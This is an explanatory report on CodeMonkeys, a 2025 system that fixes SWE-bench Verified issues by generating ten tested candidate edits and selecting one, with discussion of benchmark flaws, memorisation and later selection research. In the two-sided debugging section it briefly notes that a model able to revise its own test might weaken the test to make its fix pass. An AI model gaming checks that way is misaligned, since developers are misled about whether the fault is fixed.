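# CodeMonkeys: Stanford's 2025 system for solving GitHub issues with more inference compute

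## What is CodeMonkeys, and what problem was it built to solve?

CodeMonkeys is a research system that uses large language models to fix reported faults in software. Ryan Ehrlich, Bradley Brown, Jordan Juravsky, Ronald Clark, Christopher Ré and Azalia Mirhoseini, of Stanford University and the University of Oxford, published it on 24 January 2025. For each fault, the system drafts ten fixes, tests and revises them, and submits one. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet model wrote the fixes. *CodeMonkeys* (Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system resolved 57.4% of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of AI programming, for about $2,300. The researchers studied how best to use more test-time compute, the computation used while a trained model is answering, and did no training of their own.

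A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. Most of the codebases in SWE-bench contain millions of tokens each and do not fit. The model writes by drawing one token after another from a probability distribution, and the sampling temperature sets how random each draw is. *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute* (Brown, 2025) uses a positive temperature to get different answers from the same prompt. A code patch lists the lines to delete from and add to a program's files. A unit test is a short program that runs one piece of code and checks the result.

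### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 with the researchers behind the original SWE-bench. Each problem comes from an issue, meaning a bug report or a request for a change, that developers had already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 problems from the original set. Three developers reviewed each problem, and a serious objection from any one of them was enough to remove it, which eliminated 68.3%. Most of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified are small jobs. The developers judged that 196 would take under fifteen minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour.

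A system receives the text of the issue and the codebase from before the fix, and it must return an edit. The grader runs two sets of the project's unit tests, which are hidden from the system. One set fails on the old code and passes after the official fix. The other passes both before and after the fix, and catches edits that break something else. An edit resolves the issue only if it passes every test in both sets.

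The problem labelled django__django-11451 is a typical small one. Django is a toolkit for building websites, and its function authenticate() checks a username and password against the site's database. A site can offer several ways of logging in, so the function sometimes receives credentials meant for another method, with no username or password. Augustin, in *ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None*, pointed out that the function still searched the database for a user with no username, which the database does not allow, and then needlessly ran the password hasher, a slow calculation. Augustin suggested skipping both steps with `if username is None or password is None: return`.

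Django's ticket history links this report to pull request 11451, the proposed change that gives the benchmark problem its number. The official fix adds the shortcut just quoted to django/contrib/auth/backends.py. Some sites identify users by another field, such as an email address, and the function begins by looking for a value under that field's name. The official fix returns early only after this lookup, because the same code placed above it would reject valid credentials. Since the issue text already contains the fix, a system only has to find the right file and the right line.

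### Faults found in the benchmark since

OpenAI has since abandoned its own benchmark. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its reasoning model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the benchmark's 500. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests require implementation details that the issue does not mention. For example, the tests for one problem from the Python tool pylint import a function called get_annotation, so a working fix that gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for behaviour that the issue does not describe. One problem from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug, but its tests cover three. The auditors chose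 problems that had given o3 trouble, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the other 362. Even so, 82 faulty problems out of 500 is well above the 5 to 10% error rate once estimated by Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

CodeMonkeys was graded with the benchmark's original tests, some of which reject good edits and so lower scores, while others let bad edits through. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) later strengthened the tests for half of the problems and re-graded the 30 leading systems. About one in five of the patches that had passed turned out to be wrong, and the top score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%.

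Memorisation also inflates scores. The issues and their fixes are public, and models train on public code, a risk OpenAI raised when it released the set. For the 2026 audit, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem, for up to 15 turns each. All three reproduced official fixes or problem texts for some of the problems. The audit did not test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model CodeMonkeys uses. Given the Django issue's number and part of its title, GPT-5.2 wrote out the early return. OpenAI calls this the exact official patch, but the answer it published puts the early return above the lookup, where it would do harm. The same code also appears in Augustin's report, so GPT-5.2 may have reproduced it from there rather than from the official fix.

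Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) give more direct evidence on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*. They showed models the code just above each place that the official fix changes, without the issue text, and asked them to continue it. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet reproduced at least one changed block word for word in 12.1% of the problems, near the bottom of the range of 11.7% to 31.6% across eight models. This figure is only a rough guide, because CodeMonkeys used the October 2024 version, which the study did not test, and some changed blocks may be short enough to guess.

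Memorisation looks worse in newer models. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, found signs of memorised details in over 65% of the problems for each model they examined. When they renamed and reordered the repositories' code without changing what it does, scores dropped by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The same changes did not lower scores on issues newer than the models, which suggests that the drop came from lost familiarity rather than added difficulty.

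For these reasons, 57.4% is a poor estimate of how often CodeMonkeys would fix a bug in code its model had never seen. Ehrlich and colleagues say that the system relies on the model's background knowledge of these projects, and that new or private repositories would probably require changes to the way it finds files. Comparisons within their study are more reliable, because each version of the system faced the same problems and tests. Those comparisons are still distorted when the tests require a function name that the issue doesn't mention, because even careful selection among ten fixes can't show which will pass.

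A clean replacement has been hard to find. OpenAI first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after a second audit estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, dates the reversal to July 2026, five months after the recommendation.

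### Serial and parallel scaling

There are two basic ways to spend more test-time compute on an issue. In serial scaling, the model does more work within a single attempt, by reasoning at greater length or by writing code, running it, reading the error message and revising it. In parallel scaling, the model makes more independent attempts at the same issue.

Serial and parallel attempts fail in different ways. If the model approves a bad edit and stops during a serial attempt, raising the limit on turns doesn't help, but a new attempt lets it start over. Parallel attempts produce many candidate edits, most of which may be wrong, so the system has to choose among them, a step that a single long attempt doesn't need.

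### Large Language Monkeys

CodeMonkeys grew out of *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), a study of parallel scaling by the same six researchers and Quoc Le of Google DeepMind. The study's title refers to the idea that monkeys hitting typewriter keys for long enough will eventually produce any given text. The researchers gave a model the same problem many times at a positive temperature, a method they call repeated sampling, and counted the problem as covered if any of the answers was right. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier set in which each fix changes a single file, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct covered 15.9% of issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time resolved 43%.

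Repeated sampling could also be cheap. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model covered 29.62% of the set for a total of $10.80, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the same software framework, resolved 26.70% for $51.

Across most of their tasks and models, Brown and colleagues found that coverage followed a regular curve:

c ≈ exp(a·k^b)

Here c is coverage as a fraction, k is the number of samples per problem, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each model and task. Setting k = 1 gives c = exp(a), so a is the logarithm of the single-sample success rate and therefore negative. Because b is also negative, a·k^b approaches zero and coverage approaches 1 as k grows. A curve drawn through the two SWE-bench Lite results has a ≈ −1.84 and b ≈ −0.21. It gives 27% for five attempts, close to the measured 29.62%, and about 61% for 500. Doubling the number of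 attempts from 250 to 500 would therefore raise coverage by between four and five percentage points.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains why the climb is so slow. If one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. With p = 0.5, ten attempts nearly always include a success. With p = 0.01, ten attempts have less than a 10% chance of including one, and 250 have a 92% chance. A benchmark contains both kinds of problems, and a small number with very low p slow the rise of the average. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law if the density of problems near p = 0 also follows one and, under mild assumptions, only if it does.

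The same mathematics also affects the choice among samples. Problems first solved only after dozens or hundreds of attempts mostly have a low p, the probability that a single attempt succeeds, so their samples may include one correct edit and many wrong ones.

### The two gaps, and the three subtasks

*Large Language Monkeys* offered no way to pick out the correct edit, as a proof checker can for proofs in formal mathematics. Its 56% on SWE-bench Lite depended on the hidden tests, which a developer with a new bug does not have, so the score is not directly comparable with the 43% of a system that submitted a single answer. For 11.3% of the Lite problems, the hidden tests could also pass an edit on one run and fail it on another. Brown and colleagues tried ordinary selection methods on mathematics problems, such as taking the most common answer or the one a separate model scored highest. Between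 100 and 10,000 samples, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, while the largest gain from any selection method was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

The other gap was in the software. For the SWE-bench runs, the group had used Moatless Tools, an open-source framework that lets a model search and edit a codebase. It was designed to produce one answer per issue, so the group ran it 250 times to get 250 answers, and each run had to search the code separately. When the researchers' lab, Stanford Scaling Intelligence, announced CodeMonkeys, it said the system came from asking what they would build differently if they planned for heavy test-time compute from the start.

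Ehrlich and colleagues divide the work into three subtasks, much as an earlier system called Agentless does, and measure each one:

- **Context** means finding the files that need editing and putting them in the model's context window. The measure is recall, the share of issues for which every file changed in the official fix gets there. A different but valid fix may touch other files, so a miss here does not always doom the attempt.
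- **Generation** means writing the candidate edits. The measure is coverage, the share of issues for which at least one candidate is correct, and CodeMonkeys reached 69.8%.
- **Selection** means choosing the edit to submit. The measure is the score, the share of issues that this single edit resolves, and it can never exceed coverage.

For the Django issue, the context step has to give the model backends.py. Generation succeeds if at least one of the ten candidates puts the early return in the right place, below the lookup. Selection then has to choose that candidate over any that put the same code a few lines too high.

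## How does it produce ten tested candidate fixes for an issue?

CodeMonkeys chooses which files to show the model once per issue, then uses those files in ten separate attempts at a fix. Each attempt produces a candidate edit and a script that tests it.

### Finding the files

CodeMonkeys has a model read every Python file outside the test directories, an average of 2.94 million tokens per issue. This is practical because all ten attempts share the result. Most other systems for SWE-bench avoid reading the whole codebase. Some use embeddings, lists of numbers that let a program measure how similar a piece of code is to the issue text. Others show the model a tree of file names or give it tools for opening files.

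Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a cheap open model that the group ran itself, reads each file together with the issue and marks the file as relevant or not relevant. It also briefly summarizes how each relevant file relates to the issue.

The relevant files are often still too long to fit, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks them by importance. The system gives Claude only each file's name, summary and length in tokens, and asks for about 60,000 tokens' worth of files. Claude's answers can vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, so the system repeats the ranking three times and averages each file's rank. It then adds whole files in that order, up to a limit of 128,000 tokens. (Stanford Scaling Intelligence's announcement gave the limit as 120,000, but the paper and Brown's thesis both give 128,000.) The average issue ends up with 74,570 tokens of code.

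With these settings, recall was 92.6%, meaning that for 463 of the 500 issues, the model had every file that the official fix changed.

Most of the failures came later. Coverage was 69.8%, or 349 issues, so for at least 114 issues the model had all the official files but wrote no edit that passed the hidden tests. Some of those issues presumably had tests that OpenAI's engineers later found faulty.

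Agentless (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024), the earlier system with the same three stages, narrows the code down much further. A model first picks suspicious files from the tree of file names, and an embedding search suggests more. The system keeps the top three files and shows the model only the headers of their classes and functions. The model chooses which of these to read in full, then picks the places to edit. To write the fix, the model is given those places with ten lines of code on either side.

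A system that picked files by name alone found the right file for 78.67% of issues in SWE-bench Lite, at two cents per issue. The difference between that and CodeMonkeys' 92.6% doesn't measure what the full scan adds, because the two systems used different models on different benchmarks, and CodeMonkeys passes on far more code than three files usually contain.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a later paper on a family of reasoning models, also evaluates them with a version of Agentless that skips the search for classes and lines, so that the model can put more of its reasoning into the repair.

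### Writing the test script

In each of the ten attempts, before proposing a fix, the model writes a test, which is a standalone Python script that tries to reproduce the issue. The script's exit code, the number a program returns to the operating system when it ends, is 0 if the issue is fixed and 2 if it is not. An ordinary Python crash returns 1, so a broken script doesn't look like a reproduced bug.

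A loop that Ehrlich and colleagues call the testing state machine produces this script. They took the structure from Moatless Tools. The system runs each draft on the unedited codebase and shows the model the output, and the model then revises the script or approves it. A good script should exit with code 2 because the issue hasn't been fixed yet.

The group gave test writing its own loop because models often needed several tries to get a script working. Early drafts failed on configuration errors and crashes that the model could easily repair before it started on a fix. The separation also saves money, because the model can usually write a test without seeing the code, so the testing state machine leaves out the files chosen in the context stage. The system also clears the conversation before the next loop begins, which keeps the failed drafts out of later prompts.

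### Writing the edit

The editing state machine starts with the issue, the chosen files and the approved script. The model writes its edit as a set of replacements, each giving a passage of existing code and the new code to replace it. The system runs the script on the original and edited codebases and returns both outputs to the model. The model then either revises the edit, revises the script, or approves both and stops.

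Ehrlich and colleagues ran ten pairs of testing and editing state machines per issue, at a temperature of 0.5, and stopped any script that ran for more than 100 seconds. Each state machine could use at most eight model responses, including the first draft and any retries after formatting errors. One issue could therefore take up to 160 responses in this stage, although the model could approve its work and stop much sooner. The ten attempts ran independently and shared no information.

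The test script has to fail before the edit and pass after it, but the testing state machine can check only the first half. A script that always exits with 2 looks correct on the unedited codebase, and its fault shows only when someone runs it on a correct edit. The model can therefore still change the test after it has started on the fix, even though a model that can't pass a test might weaken it. It keeps adjusting both the test and the fix until the script meets both requirements, which Ehrlich and colleagues call "two-sided debugging."

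Results from Agentless suggest how common such scripts are. Agentless also generates 40 tests per issue to try to reproduce the problem, and discards those that don't report it on the original code. It then keeps the most common remaining test and never revises it. Xia and colleagues obtained a test this way for 213 of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite, but only 94 of those tests reported the issue as resolved after they applied the official fixes. They attribute this partly to issue descriptions that lack detail about the correct behaviour. Revision can repair tests that are wrong for other reasons, but it can't supply the missing detail.

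### An illustrative run on the Django issue

The following hypothetical CodeMonkeys run uses the Django issue described earlier, in which authenticate() searches the database and runs the password hasher even when the username or password is missing.

In the context stage, Qwen marks backends.py and other login-related files as relevant, and Claude ranks backends.py near the top. The testing state machine then starts from the issue text alone. The model's first script crashes because it calls authenticate() without configuring Django. The second script configures Django with a temporary database and creates a sample account. It then calls authenticate() with a password but no username, and counts how often the hasher runs. It exits with 0 if the count is zero and with 2 otherwise.

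On the unedited code, the hasher runs twice and the script exits with 2, so the model approves the script. But the script has a mistake. Creating the sample account also runs the hasher once, so the count can never be zero.

The editing state machine now shows the model backends.py, and the model adds the early return in the right place, below the lookup. The call count falls from two to one, but the script still exits with 2. The edit is already correct, and because the model can also change the script, it makes the script reset the counter after creating the account instead of having to keep changing the edit. The next run gives one call and exit code 2 on the original code, and no calls and exit code 0 on the edited code. The model approves both the edit and the script.

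Django's own test for this behaviour is in Debian's *test_auth_backends.py*, a copy of the test file from a later Django release. That test also sets its counter to zero after creating the accounts. It is stricter than the script in the illustration because it tries three incomplete sets of credentials (nothing, a username alone and a password alone) and forbids database queries as well as hasher calls. An edit that checked only for a missing username would pass the script but fail Django's test.

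Suppose another of the ten attempts puts the early return above the lookup. Its script may be just as good, exiting with 2 before the edit and 0 after it. The model approves the edit, even though it stops users from logging in with an email address. Django's new test would also pass, because it tries only incomplete credentials. The mistake shows up only in a different test in the same file, which logs a user in by email.

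### Limits of the design

CodeMonkeys does not use the repository's existing unit tests while it generates an edit, which Stanford Scaling Intelligence lists as a limitation. The generated script checks whether the reported problem is gone, but nothing in the loop checks that the rest of the project still works.

The Django issue shows how this could go wrong. The code that Augustin quoted runs the hasher for unknown usernames on purpose. Without that call, a login attempt would fail faster for an account that doesn't exist, and an attacker could use the difference to find out which accounts exist. An edit that deleted the call would reduce the count in the illustration to zero and pass the script, but it would also remove this protection. The edit would fail a Django test that checks for exactly one hasher call whether or not the user exists.

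Agentless uses the repository's existing tests, but only to choose among finished patches. It runs the tests on the original code, keeps those that pass, and asks the model to remove any that a correct fix might break. It then keeps the patches that fail the fewest of the remaining tests. The design of CodeMonkeys would allow a similar check inside the editing loop, where the model could still act on the result.

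When the model approves a wrong edit early, the other nine attempts help only if they proceed differently. All ten work from the same files, so if a needed file is missing, every attempt lacks it. Stanford Scaling Intelligence notes that the system varies its edits only through random sampling at a positive temperature. Agentless adds a little more variety by drawing four sets of places to edit and writing ten patches for each, so its 40 patches do not all start from the same snippets of code.

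Salesforce's *TEX*, a later system built on CodeMonkeys, uses the results of each attempt's tests to improve the others. It runs four attempts in parallel, in rounds. After each round, it runs every attempt's edit against every other attempt's test, and each attempt receives its own results before it continues. In the illustration, this would expose the misplaced early return if any other attempt's test included a login by email. Salesforce reports that the share of individual attempts that resolved their issue rose from round to round.

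*TEX* also gives a rough idea of how much a fixed set of files lowers the score. Like CodeMonkeys, it does not let the model search the codebase or open another file once an attempt has begun. Using Claude Sonnet 4, a newer model than the one CodeMonkeys used, Salesforce measured a baseline of 57.8% before adding any exchange between attempts. Mini-swe-agent, a simple program that lets the model run any shell command, scored 64.9%, and Salesforce attributes the difference to the restrictions of its own scaffold. Some of the gap may instead come from the choice of files, because Salesforce took them from Agentless and did not repeat CodeMonkeys' full scan.

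Ehrlich and colleagues expect the file scan to have trouble with private or little-known repositories. Qwen judges each file as it reads it, and a model trained on Django's code can tell fairly well what backends.py does for the rest of the project. It has no such training to draw on when it reads a company's internal code.

The same problem probably affects the test scripts, though Ehrlich and colleagues do not raise it. The testing state machine doesn't show the model the code, so the model has to write its first script from the issue text and from memory. It can recall how to configure Django and create an account, but for a private library it would have to guess the names of functions that the issue doesn't mention, and could use several of its eight completions finding out that the guessed functions don't exist.

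## How does it choose one fix, and how often is the choice right?

CodeMonkeys produces ten edits for each issue and has to submit one without access to the hidden tests. Picking an edit at random would resolve 45.8% of the issues on average. Always picking a correct edit when one exists, which Ehrlich and colleagues call oracle selection, would resolve 69.8%. They compared four ways of choosing, and all scored between those two figures.

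### Voting with the generated tests

The simplest method runs all ten generated tests on all ten edits and picks the edit that passes the most. A test from one attempt can expose a mistake in another attempt's edit. If several edits tie for first, the reported score is the average result of picking one of them at random.

Here is an invented example using the Django issue again, with five attempts instead of ten. Attempts 1 and 2 correctly put the early return below the lookup. Attempt 3 puts it above the lookup, which stops users from logging in by email. Attempts 4 and 5 delete the call that runs the password hasher for unknown usernames. Django makes this call to hide which accounts exist.

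| Test from attempt | What the test requires | Edits 1 and 2 (correct) | Edit 3 (return too high) | Edits 4 and 5 (call deleted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No hashing and no database query if the username is missing | pass | pass | fail |
| 2 | No hashing if the username is missing, and a working login by email | pass | fail | pass |
| 3 | No hashing if the username is missing | pass | pass | pass |
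| 4 | No hashing if the username is missing or unknown | fail | fail | pass |
| 5 | No hashing if the username is missing or unknown | fail | fail | pass |
| **Tests passed** | | **3** | **2** | **4** |

If voting used only the first three tests, the correct edits would win by three passes to two. But the model misread the issue in the same way in attempts 4 and 5, and the tests from those attempts pass only if the hasher never runs for an unknown username. The correct edits fail both tests, so voting picks one of the edits that removed the protection.

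Shared mistakes like this are a real risk because the ten tests are not independent. One model writes them all from the same issue text, so an ambiguous sentence can cause the same mistake in several attempts. The model can also revise each test to fit the edit from the same attempt, so a misunderstanding in the edit can easily end up in the test.

### Letting the model choose

In the second method, Claude 3.5 Sonnet receives the issue, the code files chosen earlier and all ten edits as diffs (code patches), and picks one without running any code. In the Django example, it might detect that edits 4 and 5 delete a security measure that none of the five tests checks for. But it has to compare ten diffs, some nearly identical, without any results from running them.

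The third method uses voting to narrow the ten edits to three, then asks the model to choose among them. Shorter diffs win ties for a place in the top three. In the example, the top three would be edits 4 and 5 and one of the two correct edits, so the model could still overrule the vote.

CodeMonkeys uses the fourth method, which Ehrlich and colleagues call the selection state machine, for its final score. This method also starts from the top three edits but lets the model write new tests. The model sees the issue, the three diffs, the full contents of the files they change, and the generated test that came with the top-ranked edit. It writes a test meant to tell the three edits apart. The system runs this test on the original code and on each of the three edited versions, and the model reads the results. It then writes another test or picks an edit, within a limit of ten iterations.

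The model can aim these tests at the exact point where the rival edits differ. It could not do this with the earlier tests, because it wrote them during an attempt, without seeing the other edits. For the Django issue, a test could count the hasher calls for an unknown username and find one with the correct edit and none with the other two. The model would still have to work out that one call is the right number, since the test shows only that the edits behave differently.

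### How well the four methods work

Brown's thesis gives the exact score for each method. The table also converts the scores into numbers of issues and into shares of the 24.0-point gap between random and oracle selection.

| Method | Score | Issues resolved, out of 500 | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 45.8% | 229 | 0% |
| Model alone | 52.0% | 260 | 26% |
| Voting with tests | 53.0% | 265 | 30% |
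| Model, after filtering to three | 55.6% | 278 | 41% |
| Selection state machine, after filtering to three | 57.4% | 287 | 48% |
| Oracle selection (coverage) | 69.8% | 349 | 100% |

The best method gained 11.6 of the 24.0 points, or 48%. On the 349 issues with at least one correct candidate, it chose correctly 82% of the time. Random selection would have been right 66% of the time on the same issues, because on average about two thirds of their candidates were correct, so many of the choices must have been easy.

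For the other 62 issues, CodeMonkeys had a correct edit but submitted a wrong one. Some of these errors may have come from the filter, which can discard every correct edit before the model makes its choice. Ehrlich and colleagues do not report how often that happened. No selector could reliably avoid some of the other errors, because some hidden tests require details that aren't in the issue.

The filter clearly helped the model. The model did slightly worse than voting when it chose among all ten edits, but it resolved 18 more issues when it had only three to compare. The case for writing new tests is weaker. The state machine beat a single prompt by 1.8 points, or nine issues, and the study reports one score for each method. If, for example, exactly one of the two methods succeeded on 25 issues, with the state machine right on 17 and the single prompt on eight, 25 fair coin tosses would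 split at least that unevenly about 11% of the time. Still, selection accounts for less than a tenth of the system's total cost, so even a small real gain could be worth having.

### The Barrel of Monkeys

Ehrlich and colleagues also tried the selection state machine on edits from different systems. They combined the final edits of the four leading entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard of 15 January 2025 with those of CodeMonkeys, which would have placed fifth, and called the collection the Barrel of Monkeys.

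| System | Issues resolved on its own, out of 500 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Blackbox AI Agent | 314 | 62.8% |
| CodeStory | 311 | 62.2% |
| Learn-by-interact | 301 | 60.2% |
| devlo | 291 | 58.2% |
| CodeMonkeys | 287 | 57.4% |

Because there were only five edits per issue, the researchers skipped the filter and gave all five to the state machine. It resolved 66.2% of the issues, 17 issues more than the best member resolved alone. At least one of the five edits was correct for 80.8% of the issues. Random selection scored 60.9%, slightly above the 60.2% expected from a uniform random choice, which is the average of the five members' scores.

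By these figures, the state machine recovered 5.3 of the 19.9 points between random and oracle selection, or 27%, compared with 48% on CodeMonkeys' own candidates. But when at least one candidate was correct, it chose a correct one at the same 82% rate as before (331 of 404 issues). Random selection was harder to beat because each of the five systems had already submitted its best candidate.

The 66.2% score can be compared with the 71.7% that OpenAI had reported for its o3 model, because both count the issues resolved with a single answer. However, the 66.2% result also drew on the work of five complete systems. The 80.8% coverage is higher than o3's score, but it counts an issue if any of five answers is right.

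### Why generated tests make weak judges

Later studies looked more closely at why selection fails. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to fix issues, and it scored 34.4% on SWE-bench Verified with a single attempt per issue. They then sampled 26 candidates per issue, reaching a coverage of 64.4%, and compared two kinds of selector.

The first kind keeps the edits that do best on the project's existing tests and ranks them by how many generated tests they pass. The second is a smaller model that the researchers trained on correct and incorrect attempts. It reads the full record of an attempt and estimates the probability that the edit is right. Selecting by tests scored 43.7% and selecting by the trained model scored 42.8%, and both soon stopped improving as the number of candidates grew.

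The main problem with the generated tests was that most did not distinguish correct edits from incorrect ones. For most issues, fewer than 20% of the tests gave different results for the top-ranked correct and incorrect edits. Many tests did not reproduce the bug, and others failed on the official fix because the tests contained errors. This comparison included tests by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that CodeMonkeys uses. Some tests, which Jain and colleagues call toxic, passed incorrect edits and failed correct ones, as tests 4 and 5 do in the Django example. Toxic tests were rare overall, but they made up as much as 10% of the tests for a small number of issues.

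The trained model had a different weakness, in that it relied partly on comments about the work that the other model generated along with the edit. When Jain and colleagues gave it only the edit, without the record of the attempt, its score fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. In one failed attempt at a SymPy issue, the passages that most influenced its wrong verdict included a comment that the fix worked.

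Because the two selectors made different mistakes, Jain and colleagues combined them. Their hybrid first keeps only the edits that the trained model rates highest. It then ranks these by tests passed and uses the trained model's estimate to break ties. This raised the score to 51.0%. Skipping the first step lowered it to 49.8%, probably because more bad edits could then rank highly due to toxic tests.

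Much of the hybrid's gain came from the project's existing tests, which CodeMonkeys does not use for selection. Adding them to the trained model raised its score to 47.4%, and the generated tests added the remaining 3.6 points. Generating more tests also helped more than generating more edits. Going from 16 to 21 candidate edits raised the score from 47.6% to 48.4%, while five more rounds of test writing raised it to 49.3%.

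### Checklists instead of tests

*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) describes a selector that beat generated tests without running the edits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores the codebase and writes a rubric, a checklist of what a good fix should do. One item for a SymPy issue requires a particular new method in a named class. Each item has a weight from 1 to 3. GPT-5 then reads each candidate edit and marks every item as met or not met. The edit's score is the weighted share of items it meets.

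The researchers tested this on 16 candidates per issue from each of two open models. For Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, selecting a candidate at random resolved 39.6% of the issues, selecting with generated tests resolved 49.0%, and selecting with rubrics resolved 54.2%. Coverage was 65.6%. For the weaker Qwen3-32B, the figures in the same order were 22.6%, 33.6%, 40.6% and 51.4%.

Selecting edits with generated tests barely beat a method that doesn't check correctness at all. That method, which picks the edit whose text is most similar to the other candidates, scored 47.6% for the first model and 33.2% for the second. The generated tests came from a single test file per issue, so the result doesn't show how well ten independently written tests would have done.

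Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both the tests and the rubrics, so a difference in models does not explain why the rubrics did better than the tests. But the rubrics beat random selection partly because Sonnet 4.5 wrote them. When Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B wrote the rubrics for its own candidates, the score was only about 45%. In CodeMonkeys, Claude 3.5 Sonnet both writes the edits and selects among them, so the final choice gets no help from another model.

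Rubrics can also be wrong. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 review cases in which an edit passed the hidden tests but scored poorly on its rubric. GPT-5 classed 54% of the failed rubric items as useful criticism, such as a missed edge case, and the other 46% as faults in the rubric, some of which required one particular way of writing the fix. Combining rubrics with generated tests worked better than either alone, so the tests still caught some errors that the rubrics missed.

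### Selection with and without the answers

Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gain in *SWE-World*. Their trained version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B resolved 55.0% of the issues with one attempt and 68.2% when a selector chose among eight. The selector, another trained model, predicts the test results instead of running the tests. It judges each candidate three times and picks the one with the best average.

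But the selector's input, as the paper describes it, includes the official fix and the hidden tests, so the 68.2% does not show how well the method would choose in practice. On the same task, two earlier selectors that judge an attempt from its own record, including the trained model from *R2E-Gym*, reached 59.4% and 59.6%. Their gains of four to five points are a better guide to what selection could achieve on this task without seeing the fix or the tests.

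Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, found a gain of the same size with stronger candidates. Their 32-billion-parameter model averaged 60.1% per attempt, and 32 attempts covered 79.8% of the issues. The best of four openly available selectors, none of which runs tests, reached 64.6%. The gap between the selected score and coverage widened as the researchers added candidates.

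The next table compares these results with those of CodeMonkeys. It leaves out *SWE-World*, whose selector had access to the answers. The starting score is the score from random selection or the average single attempt, except for Jain and colleagues, where it is the single-attempt score they reported separately for their model. Their test figure also includes the project's existing tests.

| Study | Model that wrote the edits | Candidates | Starting score | Tests alone | Best selector | Coverage |
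|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ehrlich and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10 | 45.8% | 53.0% | 57.4% | 69.8% |
| Jain and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, fine-tuned | 26 | 34.4% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 64.4% |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 16 | 39.6% | 49.0% | 54.2% | 65.6% |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 16 | 22.6% | 33.6% | 40.6% | 51.4% |
| Ludwig and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, fine-tuned | 32 | 60.1% | not tested | 64.6% | 79.8% |

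In each of the four rows that report a figure for tests alone, choosing a fix by tests closed between 30% and 38% of the gap between the starting score and coverage. The result was fairly steady across different models and ways of writing tests, which suggests that generated tests are useful evidence but a poor way to choose a fix on their own.

The table doesn't show which selector is best, because the selectors weren't all run on the same set of edits. *R2E-Gym*'s 51.0% is lower than CodeMonkeys' 57.4%, but its candidates came from a model whose starting score was more than 11 points lower. Even the share of the gap recovered depends on the candidates, as the Barrel of Monkeys showed, and some of the studies used a judge much stronger than the model that wrote the edits.

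## What did the extra compute buy, and what did it cost?

Ehrlich and colleagues measured coverage while varying the number of attempts per issue from one to ten and the limit on turns in each editing loop up to eight. The first few turns raised coverage a lot, probably because the model writes its first draft before it has seen the results of running any edit. After that, settings with similar costs reached similar coverage, whether the money went to more attempts or more turns. Coverage was highest, at 69.8%, with ten attempts of up to eight turns each.

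Settings with equal coverage can still produce different scores. As a hypothetical example, suppose one long attempt per issue resolves 60% of a benchmark, while ten short attempts resolve 40% each on average and together cover 60%. The long attempts score 60% because each issue has only one edit to submit. The short attempts need a selector, and one that recovers half the gap between the average score and coverage, as CodeMonkeys' does, would bring them to only 50%. Ehrlich and colleagues also found that settings of similar cost matched less closely on the score from test voting than on coverage.

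Extra turns have a different weakness, because only a new attempt can help once the model has approved a wrong edit.

### The same model with one attempt

Anthropic reported in October 2024 that the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved 49% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per issue. That is 245 issues, or 42 fewer than CodeMonkeys resolved.

Anthropic's system gave the model more freedom than CodeMonkeys does. Claude had a tool for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing files, and it chose its own steps. A run continued until Claude ended it or filled the context window of 200,000 tokens. One typical run took 12 steps, but many successful runs took hundreds of turns and more than 100,000 tokens. A CodeMonkeys attempt has at most 16 model responses, half of them for the test script, and can't open any file that the context stage left out.

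A single CodeMonkeys attempt resolved 45.8% of the issues on average, slightly worse than Anthropic's result, so its advantage over Anthropic's system came from making ten attempts and choosing among them. It isn't possible to tell from this comparison whether Anthropic's longer runs or its freer access to the codebase made its single attempts better. Longer runs also didn't solve early approval. Anthropic found that Claude often assessed its solution as correct when it failed the hidden tests.

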